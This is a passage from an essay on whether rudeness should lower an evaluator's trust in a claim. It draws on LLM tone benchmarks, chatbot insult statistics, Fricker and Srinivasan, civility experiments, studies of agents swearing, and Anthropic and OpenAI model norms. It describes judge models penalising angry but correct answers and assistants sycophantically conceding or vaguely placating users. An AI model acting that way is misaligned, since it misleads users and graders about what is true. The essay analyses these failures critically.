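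Only 4 of the 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold. With rude prompts, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower on philosophy, and Llama scored 3.2 points lower on philosophy and 1.9 points lower on professional law. In the fourth comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse on philosophy with a very polite request than with a neutral one. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no gap between tones reached 2 points.

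Dobariya and Kumar largely failed to reproduce their first result when they gave GPT-4o the same 50 questions again for the longer version of *Mind Your Tone*, published in May 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.2% when the questions were worded very politely and 82.6% when they were worded very rudely. This time it scored lowest on the neutral version, at 80.4%.

They also asked four models 570 MMLU questions and added two extreme tones. The flattering requests praised the model as the greatest of human inventions, and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows percent accuracy for five of the seven tones.

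| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score even more than threats did, so hostility can't be the whole explanation for that model's drop. Any long, emotional and irrelevant opening may distract it.

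The studies disagree partly because they tested different models and partly because the effects are often small enough for the choice of questions to matter. But GPT-4o also gave different results on the same 50 questions a few months apart, perhaps because the model behind the name had changed or because the first result was a fluke. The difficulty of the questions also matters. GPT-5 nano scored above 99% in every tone on the original 50 questions, which left little room for rudeness to lower its score. Dobariya and Kumar took this steadiness as a sign that more advanced models are impervious to tone, but on the harder set GPT-5 nano was one of the two models most sensitive to it.

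They suggest that tone might change how much internal reasoning a model does, with threats prompting some models to reason more and triggering safety checks in others. In support, they report that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, since the companies don't disclose how these models allocate their effort.

These experiments measure how well models perform, not how they weigh arguments, because the user makes no claim and the model has no earlier answer to defend. A model could score equally well in all seven tones and still dismiss every angry correction to its work. GPT-5 nano's lower scores under threats don't show that it distrusts people who threaten it, because it may only be solving problems less well in that condition. That might also make it worse at checking a rude user's objection.

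### Insults in real conversations

The company Searchable analysed anonymised messages that US users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that the chatbots resolved 24% of users' problems when the users included insults and 35% when they did not. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that the sample contained 8 million messages, which users had shared voluntarily.

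Some news outlets attributed the gap to rudeness. 24 Канал said the research had proved that rudeness directly makes answers less accurate. In *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, Caddy (2026) wrote that being rude to AI makes it less likely to fix a problem. The article also covered Anthropic's new rule against cruelty to Claude.

The figures are a correlation reported by a vendor, Searchable, whose own data point to another explanation. According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure by the chatbot, such as a wrong or invented answer, a misunderstood request or an ignored instruction. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Many of these conversations were therefore already going badly before the user became hostile. Harder problems cause more failures, which make people angrier.

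A difference in how hard the problems are could produce the whole gap. Suppose chatbots resolve 40% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 80% of the problems in conversations with insults are hard, the chatbots will resolve 24% of them. If 25% of the problems in the other conversations are hard, they will resolve 35%. The assumed percentages are invented, but they reproduce Searchable's figures exactly without any effect of tone.

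Rudeness may still have contributed. An insult could make a chatbot's replies defensive or apologetic, or replace details that would have helped it find the fault. To separate these effects from the difficulty of the problem, Searchable would have to compare users who had the same problem, met the same failure and gave the chatbot the same information about it. Even then, a resolution rate would combine users whose objections were right with users who kept insisting on something wrong.

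## Whether hostility is evidence about an argument

If hostile people are wrong more often than civil ones, an evaluator that knows this could reasonably trust them less when it has only their word to go on. Once it has checked what they said, their tone should hardly affect its verdict.

### Arguments and testimony

A reviewer who writes "this is idiotic, your loop skips the last element" is making an argument if the code is there to read. Other people can check an argument's reasons for themselves, so its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. If the reviewer instead writes "I ran your idiotic loop last night and it lost a record", and nobody else has the data, that is testimony, which the listener has to accept or reject largely on the speaker's word. How likely it is to be true depends on whether the reviewer is honest, competent and careful.

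An ad hominem argument rejects a claim because of something about the person making it. Marking down the first comment for its rudeness is ad hominem, since the reviewer's manners have no bearing on where the loop stops. Doubting the second comment because of a fact about the reviewer need not be a fallacy, because the reviewer's reliability is most of the evidence for it. Lawyers question a witness's eyesight for the same reason. But the doubt still needs a basis, such as evidence that people who write this rudely are less reliable on such matters.

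Many messages contain both testimony and argument. A furious customer who writes that a bank charged the same fee twice, against its own terms, is testifying about the charges and arguing about the terms. A judge model that has the terms can check the argument, and if it also has the account statement, it can check the testimony. An assistant that can run code can often do the same for a bug report.

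### A worked example

If, for example, 60% of civil corrections to a program were right but only 45% of hostile ones were, hostility would be some evidence against a correction. The real difference could go the other way. In Searchable's data on conversations with chatbots, about half of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had failed, so an angry user may be more likely than a calm one to have a real complaint.

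The evaluator now checks the correction by running the code. The odds change by Bayes' rule, as they did for a confident speaker. If the result is 19 times as likely when the correction is right as when it is wrong, the check multiplies the odds by 19. The civil correction starts at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and ends at 28.5, a probability of 97%. The hostile one starts at 45 to 55, or 0.82, and ends at about 15.5, or 94%. The table adds a weaker check and a check that goes against the correction.

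| What the evaluator has checked | Civil correction is right | Hostile correction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 45% |
| Weak check in its favour, 3 to 1 | 82% | 71% |
| Strong check in its favour, 19 to 1 | 97% | 94% |
| Strong check against it, 19 to 1 | 7% | 4% |

Suppose an evaluator accepts any correction that is more likely right than wrong. Without checking the content, it would accept every civil correction and reject every hostile one, including the 45% of hostile ones that are right. After the strong check, it treats both kinds the same way, so tone matters only to the extent that the content hasn't been checked. An evaluator that required 95% certainty would still accept a civil correction at 97% and reject a hostile one at 94%, but passing a second independent check of the same strength would raise both above 99%.

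In this example, hostility cuts the odds that a correction is right nearly in half. It would have to divide those odds by more than 28 to bring the correction from a 97% chance of being right to an even chance. An evaluator that checks a claim, finds strong support for it and then rejects it because of an insult is treating the insult as evidence strong enough to shift the odds that much.

The calculation assumes that the check works equally well on both comments. "This is garbage" is harder to check than "your loop skips the last element" because it doesn't name the fault, but a polite comment can omit the fault too. The check also has to be unaffected by tone. If a judge model reads the angry comment less charitably while looking for the bug, its check is weaker than 19 to 1, and tone has affected the result twice.

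### Prejudice against a speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) holds in *Testimonial Injustice* that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence supports suffers a credibility deficit, and when the hearer's prejudice causes the deficit, the speaker suffers a testimonial injustice.

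Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her used mainly the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors convict him because they sincerely believe he is guilty, not out of malice. Their prejudice is so deep that they believe this despite evidence that doesn't depend on his word.

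Prejudice is rarely this powerful, and Fricker thinks it usually shifts credibility only slightly. Even a slight shift can push a claim below the point where the hearer would accept it, as it does for the unchecked hostile corrections in the worked example.

Fricker also notes that an English gentleman might once have accused a working-class man of "impudence" for speaking to him in a familiar way. Another gentleman could presumably have used the same words without causing offence, so the offence lay partly in who was speaking. Penalising rudeness can therefore penalise people for their class, even if no one mentions class.

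But Fricker doesn't count every credibility deficit as an injustice. She imagines a philosopher who does a careless web search, mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medic and gives the ethicist's views on ethics too little weight. The philosopher has made a stupid mistake but has not wronged the ethicist as a knower. A hearer who trusts hostile witnesses less because they have proved less reliable is doing what Fricker asks. Her objection applies to a hearer who assumes out of prejudice that rude people are unreliable, and keeps assuming it regardless of their record.

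Judge models more closely resemble another of Fricker's examples, in which a panel of journal referees has a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and gives too little credit to anyone who uses it. Fricker calls this a genuine but "incidental" injustice, because the prejudice doesn't affect its victims in the rest of their lives. A model's fixed dislike of blunt writing would be similar, at least if blunt writers don't come from any particular group. It is unclear whether a model can be prejudiced in the morally loaded sense that Fricker requires, but the speaker loses the same amount of credibility either way.

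### Justified anger

Some philosophers defend anger itself. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) opens with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate in which the writer James Baldwin argued that America had built its prosperity on the unpaid labour of Black people. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, did not dispute the injustice but replied that anger about it would only make things worse for Black Americans.

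Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that anger often makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be the right response to the facts. She calls anger apt when there has been a real moral violation, the angry person knows of it and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportionate. Apt anger, she argues, is valuable in itself, much as appreciating a beautiful thing is valuable beyond just knowing that it is beautiful. People who must choose between apt anger and improving their situation suffer a further wrong, which she calls affective injustice.

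Her most useful point for an evaluator is that "why is this person angry?" can be answered with a reason, such as the thing that went wrong, or with a cause, such as a bad temper. Bigots who dismiss a woman's complaint by calling her shrill replace the reason with a cause, so they don't have to look at what she is complaining about. An evaluator does something similar if it treats "this is idiotic" as a fact about the reviewer's temper and never looks at the loop.

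The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that anger normally includes a wish for the offender to suffer, which she considers either pointless or morally suspect. Srinivasan replies that an angry friend may only want the other person to recognise the harm they did. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, describes this milder state as closer to compassionate hope, and regards the demand that victims move on to it as an affective injustice of its own. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that an accurate view of a wrong is rational, but denies that this is enough to vindicate the anger.

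Glen Pettigrove's objection, which Srinivasan reports, matters more here because it concerns reliability. Pettigrove cites psychological studies in which anger distorted people's moral judgment. Someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat at home and to believe that the cat deserves it. If anger does this generally, angry testimony deserves less trust, particularly about who is to blame. Srinivasan answers that this harm has to be weighed against what anger helps people notice. The writer Audre Lorde, for example, described women's anger at racism as a source of "clarification". Srinivasan considers the balance largely an empirical matter.

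Neither side gives an evaluator a reason to skip checking the argument. A person who misjudges blame when angry may still read a loop correctly. And Srinivasan's defence of anger doesn't make angry people more credible, because anger is apt only if the violation is real. If a user is furious about a loop that works, the anger isn't apt, but the evaluator has to look at the loop to know that.

### Tone policing and the case for civility

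Critics of "tone policing" object to people who answer a complaint by criticising how the speaker delivered it. Their objection is strongest when the complaint is about mistreatment, because the people treated worst have the most reason to be angry, so a rule that excludes angry speech excludes them first. Srinivasan suspects that such rules often exist for that reason. Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, discuss the related idea of "civility policing", in which an establishment appeals to civility to delegitimise minority views. They suggest that this can make people feel even more marginalised and make incivility look like the only way to be heard.

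The criticism doesn't apply to every remark about tone. The reply "You're right about the loop, but don't call me an idiot" answers both the complaint and the insult. Powerful people also use insults, often to silence others, and a rule against objecting to tone would protect them as well.

Insults are unpleasant, but a stronger argument for civility is that hostility makes people less likely to stay in a conversation and listen, which they must do to reason together. Vargiu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which uncivil political discussion made people less open-minded and less willing to support compromise. In two surveys by Kushin and a colleague, people who saw more uncivil political comments online thought society was less civil, and those who thought society was more civil took part in politics more. These are correlations, but they fit what happened on the Linux kernel mailing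 list, where the target of an uncivil comment most often dropped out of the discussion. Even someone who cares only about finding bugs has a reason to discourage insults, because the people who leave would have found some too.

That is a reason to enforce rules about how people speak, but a project can suspend the reviewer and still fix the bug in the loop. If it ignores the bug to punish the reviewer, much of the harm falls on the people who use the program.

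### How people respond to uncivil arguments

Experiments on people give some idea of how much a hostile tone might count against an argument. Vargiu, Nai and Valli ran two experiments that kept the argument the same and varied only whether the wording around it was civil or uncivil.

In the first, 1,340 people in German-speaking Switzerland rated their opinion on one of three issues from 0 to 10, before and after reading an online discussion that argued for one side. One issue was whether people accused of sexual crimes should have to prove their innocence. The uncivil version of the discussion introduced its arguments with lines such as "this is insane!!!", and the civil version with lines such as "I understand that people might have different views, but I cannot agree". About 41% of participants moved towards the message and 26% moved away from it, and incivility made no significant difference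 overall. People who already agreed with the message were slightly less moved by the uncivil version, by 0.12 standard deviations.

The second experiment used about 1,800 Americans and tweets by a fictional candidate on whether teenagers should need their parents' consent for gender transition. In the uncivil version, the candidate called every other opinion "just bullshit". Participants rated the uncivil tweets 1.33 standard deviations more disrespectful than the civil ones, but the uncivil tweets were only 0.04 standard deviations less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was large enough to make a penalty much above 0.13 standard deviations unlikely. The loss among people who already agreed did not recur.

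These averages may combine opposite reactions. Americans with strongly populist attitudes were more persuaded by the uncivil tweets than others were, although the Swiss experiment found no such pattern. Whatever the tone, opinions were hard to change, and 74% of the Americans didn't change theirs at all.

Other experiments do find a penalty for hostility when people rate an argument instead of reporting whether it changed their mind. PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* describes three experiments by Popan and colleagues with 356 participants. Liberals and conservatives rated arguments from the other side in invented forum discussions that varied in tone and argument strength. Popan concludes that name-calling and mockery make arguments seem less rational, even when the points are good. Vargiu and colleagues review earlier research that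 likewise found that incivility lowers a speaker's credibility and the perceived quality of the message.

People seem to think less of a rude argument without necessarily being less persuaded by it. They may decide how well it was argued separately from what they now think about the issue, while a judge model usually gives one verdict.

The penalty in judge models looks far larger. In the reruns of the CALM test, the median 2026 judge kept only 20% of its verdicts when the better answer was reworded to sound angry. The comparison is loose, though, because a slight preference is enough to change the winner between two correct answers, while a political opinion may take years to change. A proper baseline would need people to judge the same pairs of answers.

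People may also be better than models at setting tone aside when asked to, but these experiments did not test that. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that models from major companies stayed biased against answers with profanity even when explicitly told to judge only the content.

### When swearing is a sign of trouble

Rough language does sometimes carry information. In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found an example in the reasoning that AI agents write to themselves while they work. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) covers 2,655 attempts at tasks by Thinking Machines' model of that name. The model wrote "fuck" in its reasoning on 50 of those attempts. Of the 48 that were graded, 46 failed.

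About 1 in 4 of all the graded attempts succeeded, compared with 1 in 24 of those with the word. Because most attempts failed anyway, the word is less informative than it looks, but it is still a much stronger signal than hostility in the worked example. Vals AI concludes that swearing "doesn't predict failure", partly because 96% of the failed attempts contained none. It would be more accurate to say that swearing is a fairly good sign of failure, but that its absence is almost no evidence of success.

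A second report, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), extended the search to 200,353 attempts by 102 models. Only 14 of the models swore. Models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 33 graded attempts, 29 of which failed. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), 12% of attempts with any profanity succeeded, compared with 39% of all attempts.

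Task difficulty must explain some of this gap. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 267 attempts, half of them on a single benchmark that requires the agent to rebuild a program from its executable and a description of what it does. Inkling 2 Small never swore in attempts of fewer than 100 steps. Hard tasks produce long attempts, which give a model more chances to fail and to swear. A fair test would compare attempts with and without swearing at the same task.

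Swearing is also a poor guide to whether a particular statement is true. Inkling 2 Small swore when it worked out that its own cleanup command had been killing its jobs ("I KILLED IT MYSELF!!!"). Another model, Ember-1, swore when it found a bug in its own work that explained some of its errors. A supervisor who skipped the lines with swearing would have missed both diagnoses. Once the benchmark's tests have run, the swearing adds no information about whether the attempt succeeded.

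There is reason to doubt that the pattern carries over to rude people. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) observes that models, much like people, swear when a task is going badly. But the models were swearing about their own work, and the word did not appear in a message to anyone else in any of the 33 graded attempts, whereas a hostile reviewer is swearing about another person's work. If a model's swearing at its own loop means the loop is probably broken, the same inference would count in the reviewer's favour when the reviewer swears at your loop.

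Swearing habits also differ between models. When Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", it was usually in the second half of an attempt, while MiMo V2.6 Pro more often wrote it in the first half. On one benchmark, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 attempts, and its predecessor swore in none of 198. A supervisor who had learned what swearing meant in one model could therefore misread it in the next. People differ at least as much, and some studies have found that swearing helps them push through hard problems, according to TechSpot.

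### Rudeness across languages and cultures

An evaluator has to recognise rudeness before treating it as evidence, and readers disagree about what is rude. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, described in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia varied who made a political attack, how and when. Participants found an attack more uncivil when it came from a candidate the researchers had described as aggressive. A study by Kenski and colleagues, which Vargiu, Nai and Valli cite, found that women and more agreeable people rated the same statements as more uncivil than other participants did.

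Culture affects how people express anger. Srinivasan points out that some cultures teach children never to raise their voices when angry. For someone who grew up elsewhere, a raised voice may be part of being angry, so telling them to be angry quietly demands more of them than of others. Her point is weaker for written comments, because a reviewer has time to delete "idiotic" before posting, though this only helps writers who know which words will offend.

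Second-language writers often sound hostile without meaning to. Polish and Russian speakers can make a polite request with a plain imperative, where an English speaker would usually ask "could you". Translated word for word, the request becomes "fix the loop" and sounds like an order. Formal pronouns such as the French "vous" and the German "Sie" have no English equivalent, so the courtesy they convey can be lost in translation. The kernel email that sentiment tools had rated negative also came from a non-native speaker.

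In some communities, friends swear at each other as a sign of closeness, which an outsider may read as abuse. Fricker notes that a speaker's accent can affect how much credibility they get, especially from someone who meets them only once. Spelling and phrasing could similarly affect how much credibility a judge model gives a writer when it sees only one of their comments.

Applying a correlation between hostility and error from one group to another can therefore be unfair. Suppose half of a company's reviewers phrase every correction bluntly because that is normal in their first language, and they are right 60% of the time. The other half are blunt only when irritated, and their blunt corrections are right 45% of the time. A judge that applied the 45% figure to everyone would underrate every correction from the first half by 15 points. If it accepted only claims more likely right than wrong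 and did not check them, it would reject all of those corrections. If it did check a correction, and the result favoured the correction by 19 to 1, it would underrate it by only about 3 points.

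## What rule an evaluator should follow

The best general rule is for an evaluator to give separate verdicts on the claim and on the speaker's conduct. If nobody can check the claim, the evaluator may lower its confidence a little because of a hostile tone, but only if there is evidence that hostile speakers in that setting are wrong more often.

### Four candidate rules

Strict invariance requires the whole verdict to stay the same when only the tone changes. Hardly anyone defends it for every task, but some tests implicitly require it. CALM rated a judge as less robust whenever its choice of winner changed, even though judges had to pick the more helpful reply and both replies were correct.

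Under a rule of separate verdicts, the evaluator decides whether the claim is right and whether the speaker delivered it acceptably, and neither decision affects the other. Isley and colleagues imply a similar rule when they distinguish the judgment a model reaches from how it engages with people.

A blended score combines tone and other qualities into one number, usually without anyone having decided how much tone should count. Reward models work this way, and so does a judge model that rates a reply 7 out of 10 for overall quality.

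Under a limited discount, an evaluator counts hostility against a claim only to the extent that they can't check its content. Fricker's account of credibility permits this if hostile speakers really are less reliable.

### The rules in four cases

We can compare the insulting but correct code review with an exam answer that correctly explains why a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate in a vacuum: "Gravity pulls harder on the heavy one, but it's harder to accelerate by the same factor, which we'd know if anyone here could teach."

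Suppose a customer asks a shop whether she can return a lamp after 40 days, and a support agent drafts the reply "No. You had 30 days, as it says on the receipt you obviously didn't read." The limit is 30 days. Suppose also that a man writes to a delivery company, "Your thug of a driver threw my parcel over the gate and laughed at me, you useless clowns." There was no camera or witness.

For the blended score, suppose the evaluator gives up to 7 points for accuracy and up to 3 for manner.

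| Case | Strict invariance | Separate verdicts | Blended score | Limited discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting, correct code review | Accept | Accept, and note the insult | 7 out of 10 | Accept |
| Angry, correct exam answer | Full marks | Full marks, and report the outburst separately | 7 out of 10 | Full marks |
| Accurate, contemptuous service reply | Same score as a civil reply | Accurate, but rewrite before sending | 7 out of 10 | Same score as a civil reply |
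| Unverifiable, insulting accusation | Believe it as much as a civil one | Claim unresolved, insults noted | Lower score than a civil one | Believe it somewhat less, if past cases justify that |

The blended score can rank comments wrongly even in the code review. A polite reviewer who wrongly approves the loop gets 3 points and rightly ranks below the insulting reviewer, whose fully correct comment gets 7. But a polite reviewer who notices the missing element and blames the wrong line might get 5 points for accuracy and 3 for manner, and rank first with 8. Giving manner a smaller share of the score makes such reversals rarer. To rule them out, the evaluator would have to use manner only to break ties between equally accurate comments.

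In the exam, a university that sees 7 out of 10 will conclude that the student only partly understands falling bodies.

Full marks don't reward the angry student for rudeness, because a civil student who gave the same explanation would get the same marks. If rudeness had no other consequences, some students might stop making the effort to be civil. The school can handle this under its rules on behaviour, where a teacher can ask what happened and choose a fitting penalty.

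Separate verdicts on content and tone also help the people who have to check an AI system's work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers anyone who uses its Claude models, requires a qualified person to review an AI-produced grade before anyone acts on it if the exam decides admission, graduation or a professional licence. (Multiple-choice tests are exempt.) A reviewer who sees only a 7 has to work out whether the student lost marks for weak physics or for hostility.

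An evaluator can give a hostile argument the same weight as a polite one and still uphold a forum's ban on insults, because it judges the argument and the conduct separately. For example, if an insulting comment reports a bug, a maintainer can write down the bug before a moderator deletes the comment.

Whoever sets a task should include manner in the rubric if it is part of the task, as in an exam on writing business letters. If the rubric for a physics exam mentions only physics, a judge should not deduct marks for manner, because the exam doesn't test it.

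Strict invariance fails for the shop's reply because manner is part of the service, and the rule gives the shop no reason to prefer a civil version. The limited discount has the same gap because it only governs what to believe, and the shop already knows that the reply is accurate. The blended score favours civility, but it might also favour a courteous reply that correctly refuses the return but misstates the limit as 14 days. That reply could get 5 points for accuracy and 3 for manner, and the customer might later miss a return she was entitled to. With separate verdicts, the shop can require a pass on both accuracy and manner, so the agent keeps the facts and rewrites the sentence about the receipt.

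### When nobody can check the claim

The accusation against the driver is the only one of the four cases where the limited discount adds anything. Under separate verdicts, the company notes the insults and treats the claim as unresolved, but has no guidance on how far to believe it. Strict invariance requires the company to ignore the tone even if abusive complaints in its own records were false more often. Under a blended score, the company can't measure the claim's accuracy, so manner may be the only thing that separates this complaint from a civil one. The penalty for manner then acts as a credibility discount that nobody chose or justified.

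Even a justified discount often doesn't change the decision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that civil complaints of this kind are right 60% of the time and hostile ones 45%. If an investigation costs the company $30 of staff time and missing a real case costs it $400, the company should investigate any complaint with more than a 7.5% chance (30/400) of being true, which includes both of these. If it wants to be 95% sure before firing the driver, neither complaint is enough on its own.

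The discount changes a decision only when the threshold is between 45% and 60%, as when a company automatically refunds any complaint that is more likely true than not. In those cases, the company could usually do better by asking for more information, such as a photograph of the parcel or the delivery time, which it could compare with the driver's route. Either would probably be better evidence than the word "thug". An evaluator should therefore say it "can't check" a claim only after it has looked for evidence and found none, so that it doesn't use the discount as an excuse not to look.

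If the company built its complaints system on Claude, Anthropic's policy would also forbid it from using the model to score individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or their consent. A running record of which customers are believable, based on how rudely they write, would probably break that rule. A qualified person would also have to review any recommendation to discipline the driver.

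The policy also bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. That is another reason for a verdict on conduct to record what the customer wrote and leave out guesses about his state of mind, such as "enraged." A reviewer can check a description like "calls the driver a thug" against the text.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The leading developers' published norms come closest to calling for separate verdicts on an argument and its tone, though they mostly cover what the model itself says and does. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the company asks Claude to be tactful but not to sacrifice the truth to tact. It also rejects sycophancy and treats being deliberately vague to placate someone or avoid controversy as a cowardly breach of honesty.

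Suppose a furious user insists that a correct loop is broken. An assistant that checks the loop, finds nothing wrong, and still answers "you may have a point there" has broken this norm. An assistant also breaks it by answering the rude reviewer, who is right, with "there could be some edge cases worth considering". A vague answer can placate an angry person who is wrong or let the assistant avoid admitting that an unpleasant person is right.

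When Anthropic released the constitution, it listed balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult trade-offs on which it offers Claude advice. The two barely conflict in the loop example, because compassion can change how Claude explains that the loop works and how long it spends explaining, but not whether the loop works.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version, a 63-page expansion described in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, came close to stating tone invariance. It asked models to give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, and to push back politely when agreeing would not serve the user. In an August 2026 update, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which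 angry messages often contain. (So do friendly ones.)

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the guidance around five values, two of which bear on tone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The other, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. By these standards, the shop's reply about the lamp is honest but lacks care, and a developer could correct that without making the reply less honest.

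In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to one passage quoted there, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases. A rude person who is right is a moderately hard case. A model told to be both honest and caring could still merge the two into one overall impression, which would bring back the blended score.

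If an evaluator shouldn't give a claim less weight because it is made angrily, it shouldn't give the claim more weight for that reason either. Ignoring tone therefore doesn't leave it defenceless against people who shout because shouting works. A user who calls the assistant an idiot five times and adds no new detail has made one objection. The assistant can reasonably recheck its answer once, in case the user noticed something it missed, but the repetitions give it no reason to check again.

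OpenAI (2025) applied similar reasoning to instructions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which told the assistant not to let lower-ranking messages, including those with commands or moral appeals, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. A dispute about a loop differs from an attempt to override the rules, but the force of a message gives the assistant no reason to yield in either case.

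These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The experiments in which a flat "The answer should be C" overturned most correct answers used older models, but they show how far an assistant can be from the behavior these documents describe.

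### Ending a conversation

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy lists this with other cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, such as bullying and harassing people. Anthropic announced the change on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude does not cover the rude reviewer. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, quotes the company as saying that the rule is for "extreme cases", in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Anthropic exempts common forms of frustration and pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Someone who swears at Claude over a broken loop has the obvious purpose of getting it fixed. The exemption for research should also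 cover the experiments on insulting prompts described earlier.

The line is less clear for a user who has a real complaint and is also cruel for an hour. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that the announcement does not define precisely when repeated behaviour becomes prohibited cruelty.

The main means of enforcement is a feature Anthropic introduced in August 2025 that lets Claude end a conversation. Goa describes it as a last resort after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can't continue that conversation, but according to *Anthropic's Claude can now end 'persistently harmful or abusive' conversations* (2025), they can start a new one or edit and resend an earlier message.

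It is less certain whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the usage policy gives Anthropic a general power to suspend or terminate access for suspected violations, with no stated exemption for this rule. Tech Times UK reports that the company had not confirmed whether it would ban repeat offenders.

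Ending a conversation over abuse is a judgment on the user's conduct, not on their claims. Suppose a user correctly reports that Claude's loop skips the last element, Claude fixes it, and the user then sends thirty abusive messages. Ending the chat doesn't make the report wrong. If Claude had ended the chat without checking the loop, the bug would still be there. A company that counted every ended conversation as an unfounded complaint would dismiss correct reports like this one because the users were rude.

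Anthropic's reasons for the feature support this reading. It introduced the feature as part of its work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. That concern would apply even if a cruel user were right about everything. A developer who thinks the welfare question is misguided can reject the rule without changing how they judge a rude person's claims.

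Tech Times UK describes the feature as applying to conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would not help a judge model in a company's own grading system. A judge that reads one abusive exam answer has no conversation to end, but it can mark the answer and flag the abuse for a person to deal with.

Tone invariance applies only to the verdict on a claim. An assistant can still take notice of tone, and it would treat some users badly if it didn't, because some angry users are in distress. Suppose a user writes, "your stupid instructions locked me out of my pharmacy account and I've got two days of insulin left". The assistant should deal with the insulin first, perhaps by suggesting a call to the pharmacy. It should judge whether its instructions caused the lockout just as it would if the user had asked politely. Anthropic makes a similar allowance.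 According to Goa, Claude won't end a chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others, however abusive they have been.

### Acknowledging the point without answering in kind

An assistant could tell the rude reviewer, "You're right, the loop stops one item early. I've changed the end condition, and a list of five now gives five results." Here the assistant concedes the bug and reports a check that the reviewer can repeat. It doesn't need to mention "idiotic".

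Suppose a reviewer insults an assistant while reporting that its loop stops one item early. If the assistant replies, "Well spotted, even you can count to five," it concedes the bug, but the contempt adds nothing to the admission. An assistant can also go wrong by grovelling. "You're absolutely right, I'm so sorry, that was idiotic of me" accepts the insult along with the bug report, although the bug is an ordinary mistake. If the assistant apologizes before running the code, it has also accepted the report without checking it.

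The assistant can reply in the same manner when the reviewer is wrong: "I ran the loop on a list of five and it handled all five. If you have a list where it drops one, paste it here and I'll run that." The assistant keeps its position and tells the reviewer what would change it. Sympathy needs more care. An assistant can acknowledge a feeling by saying "I can see why that's frustrating" to someone whose claim is false, as long as the next sentence makes clear that the claim is false.

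Whether to mention the insult depends on the setting. The assistant can ignore a single outburst from somebody whose build has just failed. If the insults continue, it can say, "I'll keep working on this with you, but please stop the insults." This works better after it has reported what it found about the loop. Refusing to look at the loop until the reviewer apologised would delay fixing the bug over a dispute about manners. A human volunteer is entitled to do that, because reading abuse is unpleasant and their free time is limited. For an assistant, stopping work makes more sense as a last resort, and it should first state whatever it has already found.

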